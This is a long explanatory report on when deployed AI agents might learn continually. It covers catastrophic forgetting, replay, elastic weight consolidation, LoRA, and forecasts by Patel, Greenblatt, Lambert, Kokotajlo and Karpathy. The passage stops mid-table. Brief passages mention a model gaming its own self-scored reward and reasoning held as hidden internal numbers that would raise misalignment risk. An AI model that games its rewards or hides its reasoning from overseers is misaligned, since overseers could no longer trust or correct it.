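# How soon deployed AI agents will learn continually: the forecasts, and why some practitioners expect a decade of engineering

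## What continual learning means for a deployed agent

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience without losing what one learned earlier. People do this at work every day, but the artificial neural networks behind current AI systems mostly cannot. The gap has become more visible as companies sell language models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Forecasts of when agents will learn continually in deployment (the period after release, when a model does real work for users) range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. Forecasters differ partly in their views of the technology and partly in what they would count as success.

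### A correction that does not last

Suppose an assistant prepares a company's sales report. On Monday it counts refunded orders as sales, and the user points this out. The assistant fixes the total and leaves refunded orders out for the rest of the session. On Tuesday the user opens a new session and asks for the same report for another region, and the assistant counts refunded orders as sales again.

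A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the network produces useful output. By design, the weights stop changing when the developer releases the model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights. The article adds that this is a useful protection, since malicious users could otherwise easily teach a model to be racist.

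Monday's correction reached the model through the context window, the text a model can read at once while it works. The model adjusted to it through in-context learning, which means adapting to examples or instructions in the window without any change to the weights. On Tuesday the model had a new window without the correction, and its weights were the same ones that had produced Monday's mistake.

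Some products already work around this. *How Claude remembers your project*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that each session begins with a fresh context window. Knowledge carries over through instruction files that the user writes and notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. With a note such as "leave out refunded orders" in the window, the assistant would probably get Tuesday's report right. However, Anthropic warns that Claude treats such notes as context rather than enforced configuration, and that it follows short, specific instructions more consistently than vague ones.

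### Two places to keep what an agent learns

A single formula covers both the assistant that forgets and the one that takes notes. It comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that tests agents on sequences of related professional assignments:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is the state the agent stores outside them. In practice s sits in the harness, the software around a model that supplies its context, runs its actions and keeps its files and memories. e is the experience available at step n, such as transcripts, tool call results, a user's correction or a score. U is the update, whatever procedure turns the old weights, old state and new experience into new weights and new state.

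For the assistant without notes, U changes nothing, because Monday's e is lost when the session ends and Tuesday starts from the same θ and s. For the assistant with notes, s changes while θ stays the same, so the formula reduces to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). This is stored-text learning, in which notes, skills or records in the harness hold what the agent has learned. Weight learning puts the lesson into θ, or into extra weights attached to the model, so that the refund rule would affect the model's behaviour even with an empty context window. An agent can also do both.

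A person can read, correct or delete a note, or copy it to another model. But the model must have the note in its context window whenever it is needed, and apply it properly every time. A change to the weights takes up no room in the window and doesn't have to be looked up, but it is much harder to inspect and can disturb abilities unrelated to refunds.

Saving information is not enough to count as learning under either heading. The definition in *Continual Learning Exam* requires that later performance improve and that useful earlier abilities survive, and the paper notes that an agent with persistent files may continue its work without becoming more capable. Extra computation on a single question does not meet the definition either. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that letting a model search or sample longer can improve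 one answer but usually leaves the system unchanged afterward.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A neural network uses the same weights for many things at once, so training it on something new can cause a large loss of earlier abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Learning by updating weights would be fairly easy if the network kept each fact in its own set of weights.

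A model with two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is enough to show this. Both weights start at zero. The model trains on one example, in which the input (1,1) should give 2, and arrives at w = (1,1), so it now correctly answers 1 + 1 = 2. In a second example, the input (1,0) should give 3, but the model gives 1, which is too low by 2.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyse the usual update for such a model. With a single example x and its correct answer y, the update moves the weights in the direction of the input, just far enough to remove the error:

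w_new = w_old + (y − w_old·x) x / ‖x‖²

For the input (1,0), the error is 2 and the squared length ‖x‖² is 1, so the weights move by (2,0) to (3,1). The model now gives the right answer for this input, but its output for the old input (1,1) is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. The update used only the new example and included no term to preserve the old answer. The weights w = (3,−1) would have fit both examples, since they give 3 for (1,0) and 3 − 1 = 2 for (1,1).

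The obvious remedy is replay, which means training on old examples again alongside new ones. Starting from the damaged model and alternating between the two examples gives the following:

| Example just used | Weights | Answer for (1,1), should be 2 | Answer for (1,0), should be 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| old | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| new | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| old | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
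| new | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |
| old | (2.75, −0.75) | 2 | 2.75 |
| new | (3, −0.75) | 2.25 | 3 |

The error on the old example, measured after each turn of the new one, halves each time, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The weights approach (3,−1). Evron and colleagues prove more generally that if some setting of a linear model's weights fits every task, each update moves the model closer to that setting or leaves it at the same distance.

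The damage from one update depends on how much the inputs overlap. If the second input had been (1,−1), which is at a right angle to (1,1), the update would have raised one weight and lowered the other by the same amount, and the first answer would have stayed at 2. The inputs in the example are 45 degrees apart, and Evron and colleagues find the most forgetting at intermediate angles after a single pass through two tasks.

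The example is also simpler than a real job because its two facts are compatible. A company may decide next month that refunds do belong in the report. Replaying the old training example would then pull the model back to a rule that no longer holds, so a person or procedure has to decide which examples to keep.

In real networks the loss can be close to total. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a network on the 17 sums that contain a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on the 17 sums that contain a two. Within five rounds of training on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. By round 10 it was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero. French notes that people who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

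A model that fails to answer may still have the knowledge. Hetherington and Seidenberg timed how long networks took to relearn old material, and found that some which seemed to have lost everything could recover it very quickly, though French adds that later work found cases where the loss went deeper. The same ambiguity arises with language models. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as developers trained a model on one set of instructions after another. Within a range of 1 to 7 billion weights, larger models declined more. They also cite work that attributes part of such declines to a recoverable loss, in which the model no longer applied what it still knew to the old task. Anyone who claims to have measured or prevented forgetting has to distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge the model has stopped using.

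### Remedies up to 2024

Replay is the oldest remedy and perhaps still the most widely used. It preserves old abilities by training on old data alongside the new, so the total loss (the measure of error that training reduces) becomes the loss on the new data plus the loss on the replayed data. But an agent that learns for years accumulates so much experience that retraining on all of it after every change soon becomes too expensive. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies tend instead to retrain whole models from scratch at intervals, despite the cost. It also suggests that a modest sample of old data may be enough, because learning something usually takes more training than retaining it. A 2024 result, summarised by Hou and colleagues, supports this. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion weights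 on new bodies of text mixed with a little of the old, and the models lost almost nothing on the old material. That was a planned training run by researchers who held the original data, so it doesn't show whether replay would work as well for an agent that picks up a few corrections a day from one customer.

Other researchers tried to do without the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which lets unimportant weights move freely during new training and holds the important ones near their old values. While the network learns task B after task A, training minimises

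L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

The first term is the ordinary loss on task B. The second acts like a spring on each weight θᵢ, pulling it back towards θ*_A,ᵢ, its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much task A depends on that weight and sets the spring's stiffness. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

The method partly worked. On ten Atari games in sequence, a network with ordinary training never learned to play more than one at a time, while a network trained with the method learned several. It still scored below ten separately trained networks, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that some weights they had estimated to be unimportant in fact mattered. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work on image tasks in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural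 networks*. They also found much less forgetting than with ordinary training, but the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

The two-weight model shows one problem with giving each weight its own spring. Its first example depends equally on both weights, so both springs are equally stiff. If a spring counts as much as the new example, training settles at w = (2,1), which answers 3 instead of 2 on the old example and 2 instead of 3 on the new one. The old fact requires only that the two weights add up to 2, but separate springs pull each weight towards its old value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that large networks have so many spare weights that a good solution for the new task probably lies close to the old one. That may often be true, but van de Ven and colleagues call it very hard to estimate correctly which weights matter for past tasks, because a deep network's behaviour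 depends on its weights in complicated ways.

Adapters avoid the estimate by leaving the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version, which keeps a layer's original table of weights, W₀, fixed and trains two much thinner tables, B and A. The layer adds their product to the original table, giving W₀ + BA. For a table of 12,288 by 12,288 weights, about 151 million numbers, an adapter of rank 4 needs fewer than 100,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

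Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the old abilities are safe. In the two-weight model, the base stays at (1,1) and an adapter adds (2,0) whenever the second kind of question comes up, but something has to recognise when that happens. A hundred adapters also hold a hundred separate lessons, which do not build on one another the way an employee's experience does. If a single adapter is trained on one lesson after another, the lessons share its weights, and new ones can overwrite old ones. Transformer adds that adapters suit small adjustments but cannot produce large changes in skill.

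In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large language model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window. This in-context learning does not change the weights, so the model forgets nothing from training. But what it learns lasts only as long as the text stays in the window, and even the longest windows Transformer mentions, at one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), would fill up over a long job.

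Retrieval, which researchers at Meta introduced in the same year, lets the store outside the window be any size. The system keeps documents in a database, searches it for passages relevant to the task, and puts those into the window. This preserves the record, but the search may miss the right passage, and the model, reading the passage as if for the first time, may not draw the right lesson. From 2023 onwards, developers extended the idea from documents to experience by having agents store lessons from their failures and reusable procedures for later tasks. Most current agents learn from stored text in this way.

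Researchers wanted more from continual learning than avoiding forgetting. van de Ven and colleagues stress that a network that forgets less will often learn less too, and that training on a long series of tasks can gradually reduce a network's ability to learn anything new. They add that a good continual learner should transfer knowledge between related tasks, cope with raw and noisy data, and work without being told where one task ends and the next begins. Most of the classical experiments supplied clean data in labelled portions, whereas the data a deployed agent receives is neither clean nor divided up this way.

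### Three things "solved" can mean

When somebody predicts that researchers will solve continual learning by a certain year, the prediction can refer to at least three different achievements.

The least demanding is useful stored-text learning, in which the weights stay fixed but the agent's notes, skills and records make its later work measurably better than that of the same agent without them. The refund note would count if it prevented the mistake on most later reports and did not cause new mistakes elsewhere. Some agents may already meet a lenient standard but not a stricter one. In *Continual Learning Exam*, where agents kept their notes from task to task and their weights stayed fixed, the best agent passed fewer than half of the assignments.

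Reliable weight learning requires more. A developer, or the system itself, must repeatedly update the weights from experience in deployment, and each update must add something without destroying what the model had already learned. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network scoring 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that still scores 100% on the old task but never learned the new one. A test therefore has to report separately how well the model learned, how much it kept and how much computing the update took.

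Human-level on-the-job learning means learning a job in deployment as quickly and as well as a human employee does. An employee who hears once about the refunds will usually apply the rule to the next region, and may think of it when working out sales commissions. Learning this way depends heavily on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example or attempt. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described a similar standard to Transformer. He said a system would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary new experience, work out what problem it faces, and learn new things without overwriting what it already knows.

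This last standard concerns results and leaves the mechanism open. A model could update its weights reliably and still need a thousand examples where a person needs one. An agent with fixed weights might learn like a good employee through text alone, if it wrote and used its notes well enough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects something close to this. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he argues that continuing to scale existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Others think that will require a new kind of model.

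Forecasts that seem to conflict may therefore concern different achievements. Transformer contrasts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote in June 2025 that continual learning would not be solved within the next few years, with Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel was writing about a bottleneck on the way to truly general intelligence, which suggests he meant learning at the level of a human employee. Douglas may have meant that too, but "satisfying" could equally describe an agent whose notes make it clearly more useful in its second month than in its first, in which case both forecasts could turn out to be right.

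## June to September 2025: a forecast of 2032 and the first replies

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published on 2 June 2025, Patel (2025) gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a human employee does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The replies that summer disputed both his date and his account of the obstacles.

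### A hundred hours of building tools

Patel's evidence came from producing his interview podcast. He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post online, and sometimes draft essays with him a passage at a time. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short tasks with text as input and output, which ought to suit a language model.

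That might be a decent start for a new employee, but the tools stayed at that level. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what he and the audience liked, and changing how they worked. He could keep rewording a model's instructions, but the model didn't improve with practice.

He compared this to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each child away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next child has to play Charlie Parker from the notes without any practice, and Patel thinks no notes would ever be good enough. Each new session with a model is like a new child, and the prompt is the teacher's notes. The comparison works best for skills that people can't fully put into words. It works less well for the rule about refunded orders, which fits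 in one sentence and which a newcomer could follow on the first day.

Like the assistant with the sales report, the models Patel used did learn within a session. After he rewrote the first bad paragraphs of an essay, their next suggestions were good, but the improvement ended with the session. One remedy is to keep the session running and compress it into a summary from time to time, as Claude Code does. Patel found that after such a summary Claude Code often undid a hard-won improvement, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even worse outside software, where less of the job is text.

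Developers can also change the weights through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This requires an environment, which is a practice version of the task with a way to score it. Patel's editors got better without anyone building them an environment for each part of their work. He later used this observation to criticise the AI companies' training methods in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A smarter model might take a few general comments from him and invent its own practice problems, but he thought that sounded very hard and didn't know how well it would carry over to other kinds of work.

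Patel therefore estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the model couldn't learn his preferences. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher whom Patel had interviewed with Sholto Douglas, had argued instead that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

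Patel based this large claim on his own workflow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel performs at a level few people reach, and that most hours of white-collar work depend much less on this kind of personal knowledge. He also thought a hundred hours was a small investment. Many employees cost their firm more than they earn it for years, and companies had put nothing like that effort into training an AI for one position. For the essays, Mowshowitz suggested giving the model a curated set of Patel's earlier rewrites at the start of each session. For the lost optimisations, he suggested explaining them in code comments, where Claude would see them before making changes, though he didn't know whether this would work. Neither man reported an experiment, so it is unclear how much of the five out of ten came from the models and how much from the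 tools around them.

### Why 2032 and not later

The 2032 bet is on an AI that learns "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. Patel gave the example of an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. Because the bet covers any white-collar work, an agent that learned video editing this well but could not learn procurement would fail the test. An agent that learned this well across all such work by keeping excellent notes would pass, though Patel thought that unlikely.

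He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current language models, but gave two reasons for not choosing a later date. One was that seven years is a long time in this field. Seven years earlier, OpenAI had only just released GPT-1, the much weaker first model in the series that led to ChatGPT.

The other concerned computing power. Developers had been more than quadrupling the computation used in their largest training runs each year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about a thousand, and Patel argued that the supply of chips, electricity and money would not support such growth beyond this decade. After 2030, progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easier ones. He therefore expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply from then on.

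Patel's 2032 is a median, not the year he expected the breakthrough, and he called his probability distributions very wide. He expected progress to slow before then, so much of the first 50% must fall before 2031, and a good deal of the rest could fall in the 2040s or later.

Patel also thought ideas that look simple in hindsight take a long time to get working. Two years passed between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 and o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering, although the basic recipe was easy to describe. He used this example to argue that computer use would take time, and made a separate even bet on 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish. Mowshowitz answered that the two years included having the idea and deciding to pursue it. By his count, getting from knowing the method worked to a full implementation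 took about four months. He was inclined to take the other side of both bets, though he wanted the terms of the 2032 one spelled out first.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave considerable weight to long timelines in general. But he told Patel that the inability to learn continually looked like the kind of limitation that holds until someone finds a trick, as had happened with reasoning. If so, failed attempts would give little indication of whether success would come next spring or in seven years. Patel expected more gradual progress, with companies rushing out a broken early version that would give everyone plenty of warning before the full solution.

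Patel expected a full solution to continual learning to matter a great deal, because copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs, while a human editor's experience stays with that editor. He thought such a system might soon become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, without further advances in algorithms.

### Greenblatt's case that the gap is one of degree

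Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay, including its doubts about mass automation without further progress, but disagreed about reinforcement learning. He suggested that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's feedback or by judging the result themselves, and adjust. He saw no reason in principle why reinforcement learning could not work the same way, using real work and ordinary feedback instead of specially built practice problems.

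Greenblatt thought it worked worse in practice for two reasons. Current models are poor at self-verification, or reliably judging their own work, and their judgement also has to stay reliable when they train on it. If a model picks podcast clips and scores them itself, training will push it towards clips that its own scoring favours, whether or not the audience likes them. The models also have low sample efficiency, whereas people learn more from each attempt, partly by working out why it went well or badly. He regarded both weaknesses as matters of degree and said models and training methods were improving on both.

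If he is right, the obstacle could shrink a little with each new model, without any single invention to remove it. But he did not say how fast it was shrinking, and gradual progress could still take many years.

Greenblatt also doubted that an inability to learn was usually what held agents back. In mid-2025 they could not match a human engineer given three hours on a software task, and he blamed this mainly on poor planning and confusion. AI companies therefore had easier improvements to make first, which would explain why they had not put much effort into learning from deployment. He accepted that Patel's podcasting tasks might be an exception, but thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for them, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

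He considered it very plausible that better continual learning in general would build on in-context learning. A model might, for instance, carry its thoughts forward as internal numbers rather than words. He warned that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### A human lifetime against a training run

Greenblatt supported his view with a comparison of computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic a computer performs. He put the computation a human brain does over a lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and expected AI companies soon to carry out training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. The ratio is

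10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If a model learned as much from each experience as the best human learners do, and needed no more computation than a brain, one training run would provide enough computation for about 3,300 human lifetimes of learning in a single model that its developer could copy. Greenblatt concluded that companies would then have vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. Until that happens, he reasoned, models must either learn less from each experience than people do or use more computation to learn from it.

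A lack of computation had evidently not been the obstacle for some time. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, puts the training of GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as Greenblatt's figure for a human life. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person has read, but it still could not learn a job the way a person can.

The comparison can also be used to estimate how much computation a first solution might need. The brain's 3 × 10²³ FLOP over thirty years comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ per second. At that rate, the six months that Patel's video editor works, or about a thousand hours, take about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the large training run. If a model could learn as much from those six months but needed a thousand times the brain's computation, it would use about 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the training of GPT-3, for one editor at one company. An AI could therefore meet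 Patel's standard and still be too expensive for most employers. Greenblatt made the related point that Patel's rapid superintelligence might not come so quickly if efficient learning takes a great deal of computation.

These numbers are rough. If the estimate for the brain were a hundred times too low, the training run would still cover 33 lifetimes, but an error of several thousand times would remove the advantage. The estimate also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. To learn 3,300 lifetimes' worth, a model would need enough experience to learn from as well as the computation. The comparison makes it unlikely that fully human-level learning that takes little computation will arrive as a modest product feature, but it can't be used to predict when such learning will arrive.

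### More context instead of new weights

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert (2025) questioned whether models needed to learn like people. He compared the AI industry to aviation after the Wright brothers, when engineers had stopped trying to build a bird and were trying to turn the first aircraft into a modern airliner. He wrote that language models would certainly learn continually, though never in the way humans do. He found them already quick to pick up subtle context, and ChatGPT's memory feature had become much better for him. He expected this to start to seem magical with the stronger models he foresaw over the next 18 months.

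In this report's terms, Lambert predicted very good stored-text learning. A reader objected that language models still could not take in new information continuously without damaging what they already did well. Lambert, who evidently wrote the replies on his newsletter, Interconnects, answered that more context, more computation and tools would easily produce the same behaviour without updating the weights. He conceded to another reader that what Patel wanted would be a better AI, but asked whether that mattered if it was 20 years away.

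Other readers challenged Lambert on what can be stored as text. One compared ChatGPT's memory to a person with amnesia who gets through life with a very long diary. Another pointed out that a biology student who becomes a researcher gains new ways of approaching problems as well as new facts. Both are versions of Patel's saxophone analogy, and Lambert's essay answers them mainly by pointing to the trend. Long context and good retrieval could give an agent every clip Patel has ever approved, but the essay reports no experiments on whether the agent would then choose clips as well as an experienced editor.

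Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument on the *Big Technology* podcast after the host, Alex Kantrowitz, read him part of Patel's essay. Transformer dates his remarks to August 2025, but Fortune (2025) places the interview on 30 July. Transformer reports him saying there is "some evidence" that continual learning is easier than it seems, while the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025) has the slightly more cautious "maybe some evidence". In the transcript, he also says he expects scale plus "a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve the problem, but he gives no date.

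Amodei argued partly from precedent. He said reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but had turned out to need only reinforcement learning and room for the model to write down its working. He also saw no reason in machine learning why a context window could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. That is about 130 million tokens, or 65 times the two million that the largest windows Transformer mentions can hold. He said the difficulty lay in running such a model for users. He expected longer context windows to fill many of the gaps, though not all, and also mentioned methods that update the weights. In one of these, an inner loop learns within a single task while an outer loop learns across many.

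His company trains some of the most capable models, so he may have seen results that outsiders had not. But it also sells those models, and he described no result that outsiders could check. These points also apply to his claim that models may not need continual learning to have a large effect. He imagined ten million Nobel-winning biologists who could no longer read a new textbook, and thought they would still make many breakthroughs. Patel could accept that and keep his 25% estimate, since a model can speed up biology even if it cannot replace an editor.

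### Kokotajlo and the pace of research

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with most of Patel's essay. In his reply, he said that their only serious disagreement was over continual learning, which he gave a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He thought AI systems would speed up the research, and did not claim to know of an easier method.

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers and costs little enough for a company to run many copies. He expected this in early 2028, at about the same time as Patel's tax preparer. Better algorithms would then arrive faster, and faster still once AI systems had taken over all of AI research. An advance that intuitively seems due in 2032 would come later in 2028. If research at its normal pace would produce that advance in 2032, it would have to average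 at least five times that pace to fit almost five years of progress into less than one.

*AI 2027* shows what he had in mind. In it, an invented company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. The company gradually moves from occasionally producing new versions of its models to fine-tuning them again every week, and later every day, on data that increasingly comes from real work. Kokotajlo called the early-2027 system "janky", and in the scenario a more elegant and effective one replaces it around the middle of that year. By the time he replied to Patel, he had pushed back his own median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year, to 2028.

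The daily updates in the scenario are weight learning, but not the kind Patel wanted for his editor. The company trains one central model on experience from many places, so the model could improve every day at office work in general and still know little about one particular podcast. A correction about refunded orders might be in the weights by the next morning if it stood out among millions of other examples. But the rule would be wrong for a company that counts refunds differently, so the model would also have to learn which company it came from.

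Kokotajlo's argument may be circular. If an AI has to learn on the job before it can replace an employee, it may also have to do so before it can replace an AI researcher, and then automated research could not arrive first and solve the problem. Greenblatt thought fully automated AI research would probably come before AI matched the best human learners on the job. He expected developers to make up for poor sample efficiency by building many practice environments, spending heavily on computation where feedback was scarce, and training on far more data than any person sees, since many copies can share the cost of one training run.

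Even then, some of the work may be hard to speed up. Patel's example involves six months of an editor's time, and faster research doesn't shorten the wait to see whether an agent has come to know the channel. Simulated jobs could help, but only if they closely resemble the real ones.

### Separating the obstacle from the date

Greenblatt's median forecast for when AI would transform the world was roughly 2032, close to Patel's date, but he rejected much of Patel's account of the obstacle. Kokotajlo accepted most of that account but chose a date four years earlier. We therefore can't infer much from a forecaster's date about how hard he thinks the technical problem is.

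Trials of working agents can settle much of the argument about the obstacle by showing whether notes and long context are enough in jobs full of unspoken knowledge, and how many more examples than a person a model needs when it learns through its weights. The argument about speed depends on whether AI systems shorten the time researchers need to find better methods. If agents in early 2027 still made the same mistakes after weeks in a job, that would count against Lambert's forecast, because his 18 months would have passed. It would be much weaker evidence against Kokotajlo's, because he expected most of the progress to come quickly in 2028.

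## October 2025: Karpathy's case for a decade

Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. He expected agents to need about ten more years. When Patel asked him what the bottlenecks were, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (17 October 2025), he answered, "Actually making it work." His forecast rested largely on having seen how long it takes to turn a good demonstration into a dependable product.

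### What the decade covers

People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, and Karpathy had replied that this would be the decade of agents. He thought of an agent as something like an employee or an intern. His test was whether Patel would rather give a job to an agent such as Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than to one of the people who worked for him. Karpathy thought nobody could use agents that way yet, because they weren't intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input besides text, and couldn't operate a computer as an office worker does. They also lacked continual learning, so nobody could tell them something once and count on them to remember it. He expected solving these problems to take about a decade.

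The decade is therefore a forecast for solving all four problems, although people often quote it as a forecast for continual learning alone. Karpathy gave no probabilities, but suppose he thought there was an even chance of solving all four within ten years. Continual learning would then have at least an even chance, since it is one of the four. If the problems were equally hard and independent, each would need a chance of about 84%, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. They are surely related, which would lower that figure. His forecast is also consistent with continual learning arriving well before the other three.

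Others took the decade as a date for AGI. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, reported that Karpathy thought AGI was at least ten years away. In the conversation, Karpathy had applied the ten years to agents, but he later wrote on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". He defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, a much higher standard than an intern has to meet. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade was an eternity for agents but less unreasonable for full AGI. He wondered whether an agent would have to be more or less an AGI to meet Karpathy's standard.

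In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog post named after the interview, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) attributed his disagreement with Karpathy to how they define "agent". Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day earlier. He defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop, and coding agents already did this very well. He agreed that agents able to learn continually and replace a person would not arrive in 2025.

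### How he arrived at ten years

Patel said he had no idea whether continual learning should take five, ten or fifty years, and asked why Karpathy had settled on a decade. Karpathy said he had spent about 15 years in AI seeing how people's predictions turned out. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and he said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

Karpathy based that average partly on his own experience. From about 2013, much of the field, including the early OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train agents to play video games, which he now considers a misstep. His own project at OpenAI aimed instead to build agents that did office work by operating web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Pressing keys at random almost never earned these agents a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers made progress on computer use only once they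 could start from a language model, which already has a useful internal representation of what is on the page. Karpathy concluded that people had repeatedly tried to build the complete agent too early.

Mowshowitz agreed, but added that once the groundwork exists, new abilities tend to follow quickly. The web-page project fits both views, because it failed without groundwork that took years to arrive, and the same idea became workable afterwards. Karpathy had several technical reasons for thinking that continual learning still lacked its groundwork.

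### Hazy weights and exact context

Karpathy compared what a model learns in training to a person's hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its context window to working memory. A model asked about a book by the biochemist Nick Lane will often give a roughly correct answer, but it will give a much better one if you paste in the chapter.

Patel had calculated the difference for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Training gave the model 0.07 bits of weights for each token it read. In use, it stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy said he "kind of" agreed, then made his own comparison with memory.

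The arithmetic is right. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training data as about 15 trillion tokens. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* puts the weights at 140 gigabytes when each takes up 16 bits. Dividing one by the other gives

70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The 320 kilobytes are the key-value cache. As the model reads, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and keeps them so that it can refer back to that token later. Denneman (2026), in *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, multiplies these two lists by 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values in each layer, 128 numbers in each set, and 2 bytes for each number:

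2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

That is 320 kilobytes of 1,024 bytes each, or about 2.6 million bits, and dividing by 0.075 gives Patel's 35 million.

However, the ratio compares storage, not how much the model has learned. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one of them. The rest of the 2.6 million bits are intermediate results, which the model could recompute from the text and the weights. Mowshowitz doubted the comparison for a related reason, that most tokens contain little information, or none that is new.

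The figure for the weights also needs correcting, because a 16-bit weight holds much less than 16 bits of knowledge. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight (*How much do language models memorize?*). Their models had at most 1.5 billion weights, but if the result holds for 70 billion, Llama 3 could store about 0.017 bits per training token.

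| What is compared | Context, bits per token | Weights, bits per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, as Patel calculated it | 2,600,000 | 0.075 | 35 million |
| Information, with 17 bits per token | 17 | 0.017 | 1,000 |
| Information, if each token adds one new bit | 1 | 0.017 | 60 |

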